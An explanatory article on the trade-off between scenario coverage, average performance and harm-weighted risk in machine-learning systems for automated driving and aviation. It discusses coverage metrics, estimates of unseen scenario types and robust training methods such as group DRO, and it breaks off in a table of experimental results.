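# Choosing which scenarios a learned system must handle: coverage, average performance and harm

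## What is being traded when developers choose scenarios?

Machine learning means building software by fitting a model to examples instead of writing out its rules. Engineers use it in cars to find pedestrians in camera images, in medicine to read scans, and in aircraft electronics. Developers cannot collect examples of every situation such a system will meet, or test it in every one, so they have to choose which situations it must handle, how reliably, and where it should decline to operate. They want broad coverage of rare or dangerous situations, a high overall success rate, and little harm. With a fixed budget for data and testing, they usually give up some of one to get more of another.

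Developers choose among scenarios, which are types of situation the system may meet, each described by its setting, the other actors and what they do. For vehicle testing, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization, formally defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes. A scene is a snapshot of the vehicle, its surroundings and everyone else on the road. The vocabulary gives the example of a pedestrian who starts across a street while a car approaches at a set speed; the car should slow to a stop and wait until the pedestrian has reached the other side. Whoever draws up the list of scenarios must judge whether the same crossing in heavy rain is a new scenario or a variation on the old one. Any success rate "per scenario" depends on such judgements.

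The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which the designers intend a system to operate, such as road types, weather or, for a medical system, patient groups. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) gives manufacturers a taxonomy for describing those conditions. Scenario coverage is how much of the domain and its hazards a data set or test set represents. Average performance is the success rate over all cases, with each kind of case weighted by how often it occurs in use.

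For harm and risk, the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the report of a US expert committee, follows international standards. Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. Safety risk is a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. The simplest such function is harm-weighted risk. If *p* is a scenario's share of all encounters, *f* the system's failure rate in it and *h* the severity of a failure there, then, summing over all scenarios:

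average failure rate = Σ *p* × *f*

harm-weighted risk = Σ *p* × *f* × *h*

The two formulas differ only in *h*, so a developer who ranks systems by average performance is in effect ranking them by harm and assuming that all failures are equally bad.

### Why learning from examples raises the problem

Engineers write a functional specification for a conventional component and check the component against it. For a learned component, according to the National Academies, the specification is the set of training examples. No data set contains every possible camera image paired with every possible laser scanner reading, so this specification is always incomplete, often in ways that no one chose. Engineers rely on the model to interpolate between the examples, which some learning algorithms do poorly.

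Written specifications also have gaps, but an engineer can read a braking requirement and notice that it doesn't cover flooded roads. The National Academies consider it impossible to find such gaps in a large neural network by inspecting its internals. Inspecting the data is also difficult, because two camera images differ in so many pixels that every new input is far from every old one, and it is hard to say what being "inside" the data would mean.

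Even when a scenario is in the training data, a system may learn little about it. Learning algorithms traditionally minimise the average loss, a measure of error, across all examples. A scenario that supplies one example in a thousand has very little effect on that average, and the National Academies describe the usual result as lower accuracy on rare cases in exchange for higher accuracy on common ones. Accidental patterns in the data can reduce accuracy further. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background to identify bears.

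These weaknesses tend to show when conditions change. The National Academies describe a racing drone with a learned controller that beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but after a small change to the track, the human champions won easily. Models trained on scans from particular MRI machines were less accurate on scans from other machines, and models for diagnosing pneumonia did poorly on data from different hospitals. Good average performance on the original data did not predict these failures.

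### An invented example

The following numbers are made up. A developer has two driving models, A and B, and expects a million encounters of three kinds. A failure on an ordinary road causes 1 unit of harm, a failure in a work zone 20 units, and a failure on a flooded road 100 units.

| Scenario | Encounters | Severity | A: failure rate | A: failures | A: harm | B: failure rate | B: failures | B: harm |
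|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road | 989,000 | 1 | 1% | 9,890 | 9,890 | 1.2% | 11,868 | 11,868 |
| Work zone | 10,000 | 20 | 5% | 500 | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 4,000 |
| Flooded road | 1,000 | 100 | 20% | 200 | 20,000 | 5% | 50 | 5,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 1.06% | 10,590 | 39,890 | 1.21% | 12,118 | 20,868 |

Model A has better average performance than Model B but causes about twice as much harm. Its 200 failures on flooded roads make up less than 2% of its failures but account for half of its harm. Model B fails 1,978 more times on ordinary roads, which adds 1,978 units of harm, but it causes 21,000 fewer units in the other two scenarios.

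The example depends on many assumptions, above all that the developer knows the frequencies and severities. If the two higher severities are reduced in proportion, B stays ahead until a work-zone failure is only about 1.9 times as bad as an ordinary one and a flooded-road failure about 9.4 times as bad. If the frequencies are wrong instead, B stays ahead until work zones and floods are roughly a tenth as common as in the table, which might well describe a fleet in a dry town with few roadworks. The ranking holds despite fairly large errors here, but only because the gap between the models is wide, and a small revision could reverse the order of two closer models.

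Errors in the other direction also matter. If floods become ten times as common and ordinary roads correspondingly less common, the two averages nearly meet (1.23% against 1.25%, still favoring A), but A's harm grows to more than three times B's. A team watching only the averages would see the two models converging. Frequencies do shift like this with the seasons and when a system enters new cities, so the National Academies want researchers to build public data sets that divide a task into scenarios, quantify the severity of harm in each, and give a range of possible frequencies. The learning task would be to keep risk below a tolerable level across that range. The committee notes that few public data sets of any kind exist for safety-critical systems.

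Other assumptions in the table are easier to overlook. It assigns each encounter to exactly one scenario, although a real work zone can also be flooded. It gives every failure in a scenario the same severity. Its severity scale counts a hundred minor failures as equal to one grave one, which many people would reject if the minor failures were scraped bumpers and the grave one a death. The table also leaves out any scenario that nobody thought of.

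### Two engineering cultures

A developer who pursues average performance gets Model A. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), two members of the committee behind the National Academies report trace that pursuit to the habits of machine-learning researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, said that these researchers have generally concentrated on average-case accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case, particularly where a machine could hit a pedestrian or a worker. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, who chaired the committee, said the two groups also approach design differently. Safety engineers restrict the domain until they reach the safety they need, while machine-learning researchers try to build a model that generalises across all environments.

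The best image classifier that the National Academies cite was right 97.0% of the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They compare this with a common baseline for safety-critical systems of one error in a billion. The comparison is loose because a benchmark score counts photographs, while failure rates for safety equipment usually count hours of operation, and a car sees the same pedestrian in many successive frames. The committee also describes its report as a snapshot from the end of 2024. Still, no plausible change of units closes a gap of seven orders of magnitude, and the committee concludes that existing learning methods cannot close it alone. The surrounding system has to provide the rest, for instance through radar that works when the camera does not, or through a component that can report its own uncertainty so that the car slows down.

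The model with the best worst-case performance can still cause the most harm, so developers are not simply choosing between average and worst-case performance. Suppose a third invented model, C, fails in 4% of encounters of every kind. Its worst-group performance, meaning its success rate in the scenario where it does worst, is 96%, against 95% for B and 80% for A. Yet C causes 51,560 units of harm, more than A or B, because it fails so often on ordinary roads. The National Academies warn of a version of this problem, in which a single model built to withstand every shift in conditions may be so conservative that it performs poorly.

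The committee's formal description of safety engineering is closer to the harm column than to the worst case. Engineers identify the possible harms, estimate the severity and probability of each, combine the two into a risk, and change the design until the risk is tolerable. The National Academies add that engineers, companies, regulators and the public should work out together what counts as tolerable. Accepting too much risk reduces safety, while accepting too little hinders innovation.

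### Where the choice is made

Developers make this trade, deliberately or not, when they choose the training data, the test set, the operational design domain and the acceptance threshold.

Dietterich complained, in Frueh's account, that training data are frequently a by-product of ordinary business, collected without regard to the setting in which the system will work. The National Academies recommend starting instead from a catalogue that divides the operating domain into scenarios. For each scenario and each learned component, the designers then specify how much data to collect and how it should vary. They first collect a small amount and plot a learning curve, which shows accuracy against the amount of data. They use the curve to set an accuracy target and estimate the cost of reaching it. The committee acknowledges that the target is a compromise between the price of data, the remaining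 error rate, and the expense of catching those errors elsewhere in the system. Developers can also keep the data unchanged and have the training algorithm weight errors more heavily when they do more harm, a technique known as cost-sensitive learning.

The failures a team sees depend on which scenarios are in its test set, and how often. A test of 1,000 encounters drawn at the frequencies in the example would contain about ten work zones and one flooded road. A team using it to compare A and B would learn almost nothing about the two scenarios on which they differ. The National Academies want engineers to verify performance in each scenario and a separate team to specify and collect the test data, so that whatever the training team left out is not automatically left out of the test too.

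Developers can also exclude a scenario from the domain. If A's developers exclude flooded roads, the harm A causes falls from 39,890 units to 19,890, slightly less than B causes with flooded roads included. The same exclusion reduces B's harm to 15,868. These figures assume that the car recognises every flooded road and that stopping before one harms nobody. The first assumption is doubtful because the component that checks whether a vehicle is still inside its domain may itself be learned, in which case it also makes errors.

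Someone then has to decide what result is good enough. With the same test results, model A passes and model B fails if the threshold is "no more than 1.1% failures overall", but B passes and A fails if it is "no more than 5% failures in any scenario". A threshold may also be based on human performance. UN News (2026) reported that new United Nations rules for automated driving require performance at least equal to a competent human driver's.

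The rules for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space, include several of these choices. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) confines the function to parking areas and to speeds of at most 30 km/h. In return for this narrow domain, the Commission made it possible for manufacturers to sell such cars in unlimited numbers, while other fully automated vehicles remained limited to 1,500 registrations per type a year. The car must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path in the direction of travel, which is a strict threshold that doesn't rely on averages. The Commission lists basic test scenarios, including an object just behind a curve, an object on a ramp and a road user who crosses in front of the moving car. The manufacturer selects the scenarios that fit its domain, and the approval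 authority can demand more and sets the pass and fail criteria.

Several of the collision tests use what the European Commission calls the smallest relevant object, which it defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking function can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies this size, so the tests don't cover a smaller child unless the approval authority requests it.

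## How can anyone tell whether the important scenarios are covered?

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), is the standard that deals most directly with this question for road vehicles. It covers cases where every part works as built but the car still behaves dangerously, for example because its software cannot interpret the camera image. ISO considers this a particular problem for functions that use machine learning. A separate standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a failed chip.

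ISO sorts scenarios into four groups by whether developers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. For example, a flooded road is known and hazardous if the car has failed a test on it, but known and not hazardous if the car stops safely. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that ISO wants developers to evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios and modify the system until hazardous behaviour is acceptably unlikely. Developers can't do that for scenarios they don't know about, so they have to show by statistical testing that the risk from those is low enough. Testing also reveals some of the unknown scenarios, and developers can then modify the system to handle them.

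The 2023 literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (SOTIF is short for the standard's name) describes the goal as minimising the set of unknown hazardous scenarios. But Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that the risk from a set of scenarios depends on their frequency and severity as well as their number.

ISO also requires "sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space" (quoted in Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, 2025), but developers have to work out for themselves what is sufficient. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but no metric for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262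 even defines "hazardous behavior", so two teams could disagree about whether a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag is behaving hazardously.

### Attributes and their combinations

The simplest measure starts from the operational design domain. A developer lists its attributes, such as road type or lighting, and checks whether the data contain enough examples of each. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, turn this into a percentage. They sort scenes into categories such as "cut-in", where another car moves into the lane ahead, and attach tags such as "truck" or "vehicle alongside on the left". Each pairing of a category with a tag is a cell. If a developer wants at least *n* scenes in every cell, then, summing over all cells:

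coverage = Σ min(*n*, scenes in the cell) / (*n* × number of cells)

The cap at *n* prevents a very common cell from making up for an empty one.

The team tried this on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated car and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, with 18 tags. Each of the 180 cells contained at least ten scenes, so coverage for *n* = 10 was 100%. For *n* = 100, their counts give 96.6%. Nine cells have fewer than 100 scenes, and in eight of them the automated car is itself changing lanes. Only 13 scenes show it merging between two vehicles while another vehicle nearby moves to the left. The score is an average over cells, so it can hide a weak cell just as average accuracy hides a weak scenario.

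The 18 tags describe vehicle types, positions, relative speeds and manoeuvres. None describes rain, darkness, roadworks or a pedestrian on the hard shoulder, so the 100% score does not measure coverage of these. De Gelder and colleagues expect real applications to need many more tags and categories. They also found that their ten categories accounted for about 75% of the recorded time. In the remaining quarter, there was no other vehicle, or none was doing anything on their list. Adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise the figure to 100% without any more driving. Two crude categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would also score 100%. Finer categories describe traffic better, but they spread the same scenes over more cells and so tend to lower the tag score.

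The researchers wanted a metric on which 100% is achievable, a requirement they take from earlier work on testing robots. This makes sense if a team will use the number to decide when to stop testing. But it requires a finite list of scenarios, and the metric leaves out any scenario that nobody listed. A team therefore learns very little from attribute coverage about the unknown hazardous scenarios in ISO's scheme.

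Counting attributes one at a time also misses hazards that need several conditions at once. In an ISO example, a motorway assistant relies on a camera to check that the driver is paying attention. Harm requires that the driver is inattentive, that one condition makes the car steer wrongly, and that another stops the camera from detecting the inattention. A test set could contain many examples of each but none with all three together.

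Testing every combination is rarely possible. If a developer describes the domain with ten attributes and gives each four values, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 full combinations. But there are only 720 pairs of values (45 ways to choose two attributes, with 16 pairs each) and 7,680 triples (120 ways to choose three attributes, with 64 triples each). Each test sets all ten attributes, so it covers 45 pairs and 120 triples at once, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover every pair.

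Combinatorial coverage is appealing because it requires few tests. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) notes that developers usually base their coverage arguments on single factors or on combinations of two or three. But thirty tests can cover at most 3,600 of the 7,680 triples, so even if they cover every pair, they leave more than half of the triples untried, possibly including an important one.

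The score also depends on which attributes the team lists. Suppose the team has tested every pair, then realises that it left out road surface and ran every test on dry asphalt. Adding road surface as an eleventh attribute with four values raises the number of pairs to 880, of which the old tests cover 760. Coverage falls from 100% to 86% although the car and the tests have not changed, and it would have stayed at 100% if the team had not noticed the omission.

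### Letting the recordings define the types

An algorithm can group recorded scenes by similarity, which depends less on anyone's imagination. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to match each three-second scene from the highD dataset to the nearest of a fixed number of typical patterns. They built catalogues of 64, 128 and 256 patterns, though the network used only 253 of the 256. They then asked how much data they would need to call each catalogue complete.

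They borrowed the answer from a puzzle about a collector who buys coupons at random until the set is full. Their version adds one imaginary scenario type, which has a chosen frequency and is missing from the catalogue. How many scenes must a team record to be 95% sure of having met every type, including the imaginary one? For a single type with frequency *p* the answer is roughly 3/*p*, so a type that makes up one scene in a thousand needs about 3,000 scenes. With a whole catalogue, the team simulated the draws:

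| Types in the catalogue | Scenes needed, missing type at 0.1% | At 0.01% | At 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

The network had 9,841 training scenes. At the 0.1% level, that is more than twice what the 64-type catalogue needs but only about a third of what the 128-type catalogue needs, so whether the same recordings count as complete depends on how finely the network sorts them. The larger catalogue probably needs so many more scenes because of its rarest types. A requirement of 30,000 scenes corresponds to a type that occurs once in 10,000 scenes, or about once in the training set.

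Roßberg and colleagues say they have no reliable way to choose the number of types, and they call their figures approximate because they ran far fewer simulations than their own formula required. They also balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and lane keeping were about equally common, which they are not in ordinary motorway traffic. The frequencies in the catalogue therefore describe the balanced data rather than real roads.

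A traffic scene can also be drawn as a graph, with a point for each road user and lines for relations such as "follows" or "approaches in the opposite direction". Mühlenstädt and Bause defined 18 small graphs by hand, including a line of vehicles at an intersection and a "cut-out", in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane. They then used a program to search for these patterns in 17,000 real scenes from Argoverse 2.0, a data set recorded in six US cities, and in 2,050 scenes they generated in CARLA, a driving simulator. Overall, the patterns covered 62% of the road users, so more than a third were not part of any pattern on the list.

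The comparison between the two sets is more useful than the total. Cut-outs at intersections appeared in 8.2% of real scenes but only 0.3% of simulated ones. Simple following was more common in the simulator, at 42.3% against 31.8%. Even where both sets contained a pattern, the simulator often lacked some of its speeds, such as neighbouring vehicles at 12 to 15 metres per second. A team that had tested only in this simulated traffic could use these figures to decide what to generate next. But the gaps come from the researchers' own traffic script, and another script might close them. Their figures for combinations of patterns are harder to use, because the combinations have names like "merging" and "overtaking" that do not match the 18 patterns they defined. The method also treats real recordings as the reference, so it cannot reveal anything that the recordings also lack.

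Coverage measures of this kind need a label for every scene, and labelling one by hand takes 10 to 15 minutes, according to Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) in *SCOUT*. At that rate, their 90,000 scenes from the test fleet of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, would take at least 15,000 hours. They fine-tuned a large model that handles both images and text to recognise 68 types of traffic conflict, such as a car turning across another's path. They then trained a much smaller model, also called SCOUT, to imitate it. SCOUT uses data that the vehicle's perception system has already computed, and it labels a scene in 7.3 seconds, compared with 69.4 seconds for the large model.

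SCOUT's average F1 score across the conflict groups was 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the large model. F1 combines precision, the share of assigned labels that are correct, with recall, the share of real conflicts that the model finds. For conflicts involving a turning vehicle, precision was 0.79 and recall was 0.72. If SCOUT reports 100 such conflicts, about 79 are real, and it has missed about 31 others. False labels can make a type of scenario look covered when it isn't, a danger that de Gelder and colleagues also raise about their own metrics. The true error could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest, because a mostly automated tool produced the reference labels, which Yildiz and colleagues call human. The scores measure how well SCOUT labels scenes, and the experiment did not test whether Nuro's 90,000 scenes cover its operating domain.

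### How often something new turns up

A developer can learn something about missing types without listing them, by watching how often the data still bring surprises. The usual tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes it as estimating the probability that the next observation belongs to a type seen exactly *k* times so far. For types never seen at all, *k* is zero and the rule is very short:

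chance that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / total encounters

We can see why this works by removing one encounter from the data and checking whether its type still appears among the rest. It will be missing only if that encounter was the only example of its type. The share of encounters for which this is true is therefore the number of types seen once divided by the total number of encounters. This is how often an encounter would have been of a new type, given all the others.

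Suppose a fleet has recorded 100,000 encounters, and 40 scenario types appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next encounter is of an unseen type is 40/100,000, or 0.04%. In a million more encounters under the same conditions, about 400 should belong to types missing from the original data. They might all be of one type or of 400 different types. *Two Questions about Data-Oriented Parsing*, which applies the method to language, notes that the method doesn't differentiate among unseen types.

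The estimate holds only "under the same conditions" because the method assumes that scenarios are drawn independently from a fixed mixture. A fleet that moves from Phoenix to Boston encounters a different mixture. Scenarios may also not be independent. One storm can flood forty roads in an afternoon, which makes floods look like a well-documented type although the fleet has seen only one storm. The estimate also depends on how people define the types. Finer distinctions leave more types with a single example and raise the estimate, much as they raised the data requirements in the highD study.

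Even a perfect estimate of how often new types occur would not measure harm. If the car fails in half of the 400 new encounters, the harm depends on how severe those 200 failures are. On the severity scale of the invented example in the previous section, they cause 200 units of harm if they are as mild as failures on an ordinary road. If they are as severe as failures on a flooded road, they cause 20,000 units, nearly as much as model B caused in all its million encounters. The Good–Turing estimate is 0.04% in both cases. Attribute, combination and cluster coverage also count what is missing without measuring its severity. To estimate the risk from a gap in coverage, a developer also needs the failure rate and the severity inside the gap, and for unseen types there are by definition no data on either.

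A partial remedy, for cells that are on the list, is to weight each one by the harm a failure there could do and to demand more examples where the weight is high. This also requires estimates of how often each cell occurs. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, argue that only data from customers' own cars can supply representative frequencies. They are developing a way for cars to reduce each drive to a compact description that the car could send back wirelessly.

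### Does the supply of rare cases run out?

Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks the estimate will not fall towards zero as a fleet drives further, so developers cannot rely on waiting until almost nothing is new. His *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes the rare cases on public roads as a "heavy tail": a huge number of events, each so unlikely that it is probably missing from the training data, but together frequent enough to matter.

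Much of Koopman's argument concerns combinations of ordinary things. Any good training set includes stop signs, poles and people. If a person is resting a hand on a fixed signpost, the car should stop and then proceed. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it to "slow". Developers who checked coverage against a list of objects would count both scenes as covered. Koopman adds local customs and events, such as using chairs to reserve parking spaces, and the first day of school. The world also keeps changing, so new cases arrive while developers deal with the old ones. He thinks the industry is at least a decade from handling enough cases that the remaining ones are tolerable, if it can do so at all, and notes that companies already rely on remote human assistants when a car's software is uncertain.

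Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and holds that every mistake an automated vehicle makes, equipment defects aside, is by definition an edge case. On that definition, there will be edge cases for exactly as long as there are mistakes, and no observation could count against Koopman's claim. A developer can, however, test the claim about the heavy tail.

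If a thousand rare types each had a frequency of one in a million, together they would make up 0.1% of encounters. After 100,000 encounters, about 0.09% of future encounters would still be of a type not yet seen. After a million, the figure would be about 0.037%, and after ten million it would be practically zero, because there are no rarer types left to find. Under a heavy tail, there are always many more types at the next level of rarity, so the rate of discovery falls much more slowly. In one such distribution, a tenfold increase in data would cut the unseen share only from 0.04% to 0.025%, and another tenfold increase would cut it to 0.016%.

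A company could plot its Good–Turing estimate against the amount of driving, with the definition of a type held fixed, and see which way the curve bends. Neither Koopman nor any of the coverage studies above plots such a curve. His evidence is a set of examples and the experience of an industry that, in his account, spent tens of billions of dollars before recognising that it couldn't catch every case. That makes a heavy tail plausible but doesn't show how heavy it is. A flattening curve would be strong evidence for his view, while a steep one would count against it only in the places where the fleet had driven, and only for types common enough to show up in its data.

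A never-ending supply of new scenario types does not mean a never-ending supply of serious failures. Koopman makes this point about people, who slow down when something unfamiliar feels wrong. A car that did the same might handle thousands of unseen types acceptably, but he worries that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in these cases and fail to request help. He also warns that retraining may not fix a known failure, citing a school district's attempt to help Waymo's robotaxis learn to stop for school buses. If he is right about retraining, a scenario can be well represented in the data and still be hazardous, and no coverage score would show it.

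### Complete and representative data for aircraft

In its published guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to show that their data are both complete and representative relative to the operational design domain. Data are complete if they cover every part of the domain, and representative if they contain its conditions in the same proportions as in operation. EASA began turning its guidance into rules with a formal proposal in November 2025. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, have been developing a joint industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for aeronautical products that use machine learning.

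The two requirements conflict when a condition is rare. In the invented driving domain, one encounter in a thousand is a flooded road, so a representative set of 100,000 encounters contains about 100 floods. If the engineers decide they need 1,000, they have to collect ten times as many as ordinary operation would supply. The set is then more complete but less representative, and a success rate calculated from it will be wrong for the domain as a whole unless the engineers correct for the extra floods.

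Engineers can weight the extra floods down to their real frequency, or keep a separate test set in the original proportions. They also need those proportions for the Good–Turing estimate, because if someone has sought out rare encounters, the number of types seen only once no longer indicates how often ordinary operation will produce something new.

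## Does training for rare dangerous cases cost average performance?

Engineers who have collected extra examples of floods can also give them a larger share of the training than floods have in nature. In published experiments, giving rare groups extra weight has usually lowered average accuracy, by between almost nothing and about eight percentage points, though in one study of driving it reduced failures overall. The effect on average performance depends largely on whether the model can distinguish the rare cases from the common ones, and on how much it still has to learn about both.

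Ordinary training minimises the mean loss. If *p* is a group's share of the training data and *L* is the average loss within that group, then, summing over groups:

mean loss = Σ *p* × *L*

The alternative is to minimise the loss of whichever group does worst:

worst-group loss = the largest *L* of any group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, trains a model to minimise the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) consider a developer who doesn't know how common each group will be in use and wants the lowest loss under the least favourable mix. The loss for any mix is a weighted average of the group losses, so no mix can be worse than one made up entirely of the worst group. Minimising the loss under the least favourable mix therefore means minimising the worst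 group's loss.

Neither the mean loss nor the group DRO loss includes severity, although cost-sensitive learning can add it to the mean loss. Group DRO doesn't require estimates of how frequent or severe a hazard is, but it does require a group label for every training example, so it gives no special protection against hazards that nobody listed.

### What each technique does to the gradient

A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, a program takes a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. It then adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. The gradient for a batch is an average over its examples. If one training example in a thousand shows a flooded road, about 77% of batches of 256 contain no flood, and in those steps the network learns nothing specific to floods.

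Reweighting multiplies the loss of each rare example, and therefore its gradient, by a fixed factor. With a factor of 100, floods have about 9% of the total weight. But they still appear in fewer than a quarter of the batches, so they contribute a large gradient to those batches and none to the rest. Oversampling instead draws the rare examples more often. If floods make up 9% of the samples, the average gradient is the same as with reweighting, but each batch contains about 23 floods, so their contribution varies less between batches. However, the network trains on the same few floods repeatedly and may memorise them.

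Developers can also mine for hard examples by picking out those on which the model has a high loss. Examples the model already handles have small gradients, so leaving some out changes little. Mining needs no list of groups, but it also picks out wrongly labelled examples, because they have a high loss too.

Synthetic data add new rare examples instead of repeating old ones. The National Academies mention both simulators and generative models as sources. Because the new examples differ from one another, the network can learn more about floods from them than from copies. But it learns floods as the simulator depicts them, so if the simulator renders water badly, the system is trained on that mistake.

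Group DRO gives each group a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and adjusts them during training. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm multiplies a group's weight by an exponential function of its latest loss, rescales all the weights, and takes a gradient step in proportion to the group's new weight. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 2 and 0.1, and the step size for the weights is 0.1. After one example from each, the group with the higher loss has 55% of the weight. After twenty from each, it would have 98% if the losses had not changed. In practice, that group's loss should fall as it gets more training, and weight then moves to another group. These updates add less than 5% to the running time.

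For simple loss functions with a single valley, some choice of fixed weights always gives the same model as group DRO. Neural networks have more complicated losses, for which such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example in which group DRO reaches a worst-group loss of 0.6 while every choice of fixed weights leads to 1.0.

### When the two aims conflict

Suppose a car must keep the same following distance on all roads. The ideal is 30 metres on dry roads and 90 metres on ice, one kilometre in a thousand is icy, and the loss is the square of the error in metres. The distance with the lowest mean loss is 30.06 metres. The distance with the lowest worst-group loss is 60 metres, which is off by 30 metres on both dry roads and ice. Choosing 60 metres instead of 30.06 cuts the loss on ice from about 3,593 to 900, but raises the mean loss from 3.6 to 900.

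Most of the increase in mean loss comes at the longer distances. Going from 30.06 to 31 metres cuts the loss on ice by 112 and raises the mean loss by only 0.9, whereas going from 59 to 60 metres cuts the loss on ice by 61 and raises the mean by 59. Something similar should happen in more complicated models, because small changes from the point of lowest mean loss hardly affect the mean but can affect a rare group a lot. A little extra weight on rare cases therefore barely raises the mean loss, but each further increase in weight raises it more.

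If the car can detect ice, it can keep a distance of 30 metres on dry roads and 90 on ice, so preparing for ice doesn't have to worsen its performance on dry roads. A neural network needs enough parameters to represent both rules and an input that shows which one applies. If black ice and wet asphalt look the same in the camera image, a larger network won't help.

Performance on rare cases can also conflict with average performance when a feature, like the snow behind the bears, is useful in most cases but misleading in the rest. A model that stops using it does better on bears without snow, but loses a clue that usually worked. If many of a group's labels are wrong, its loss stays high no matter how long the model trains, so group DRO keeps giving weight to a group that has little left to teach the model. A fixed data budget also forces a choice, since money spent on staging floods can't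 be spent on recording ordinary traffic.

There is no reason to expect a trade-off when the model has learned too little from both the rare dangerous cases and the ordinary ones. A network also learns about lanes, kerbs and other cars from footage of a flooded road. The gradients from the two groups then point in broadly the same direction, so a training step that reduces the loss on one also reduces it on the other.

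### The curse of rarity

Koopman worried that rare scenarios have a heavy tail. Liu and Feng argue in a 2024 commentary, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, that the rarity itself matters more than the shape of the distribution. Dangerous events are very unlikely and depend on a vast number of variables, such as weather, road layout and how people behave, so most driving data contain almost no information about them. They say that ordinary examples in driving perception often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios of less than a thousand to one. As a car becomes safer, it also has fewer dangerous events to learn from, which makes further improvement harder.

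Their mathematical argument concerns noise in the gradient. Let *p* now be the probability that an example is safety-critical, and *Y* one component of its gradient, with mean *μ*. Liu and Feng assume that ordinary examples contribute nothing to *μ* on average. A program could then set their gradients to zero and still have the right average. If the typical squared gradient is also the same for both kinds of example, only a fraction *p* of the squared gradients remains. For a batch of *n* examples:

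variance using all examples = (E[*Y*²] − *μ*²) / *n*

variance using critical examples only = (*p* × E[*Y*²] − *μ*²) / *n*

The second variance is at most *p* times the first, so when one example in a thousand is critical, ordinary training has at least a thousand times the variance. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, but the variance grows in proportion to 1/*p*.

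Suppose that all critical examples have the same gradient and the developer wants to estimate the average gradient to within about 10%. This takes about 100,000 examples, about 100 of them critical, if the gradients of the ordinary examples are set to zero, and about 100 million examples if those gradients are left in.

But assuming that ordinary examples contribute nothing rules out a trade-off from the start, because leaving them out then can't hurt performance. The assumption is plausible in Liu and Feng's example, which trains simulated vehicles to drive dangerously around a car under test. A model that drives the car itself, however, learns to stay in its lane from uneventful traffic. Liu and Feng say it is enough for ordinary examples to contribute far less than critical ones. They also consider the assumption about squared gradients most realistic at the start of training, when the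 parameters are random. Once a network handles ordinary cases well, their gradients shrink, and the noise from them should shrink too. The theorem is therefore a good reason to sample dangerous cases more often, but only weak support for discarding all the others.

Besides collecting or generating more examples of rare events, Liu and Feng suggest developing models that generalise better, since people typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours. They also suggest making dangerous events less frequent, for instance with roadside sensors that send a car data its own sensors miss.

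### Experiments with images and text

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three data sets with misleading clues. In Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the model has to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. They compared group DRO with ordinary training and with oversampling that gives every group an equal share, tuning the settings for each method. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

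| Data set | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Oversampling: average | Oversampling: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 63.7 | 95.1 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 47.8 | 92.9 | 83.3 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
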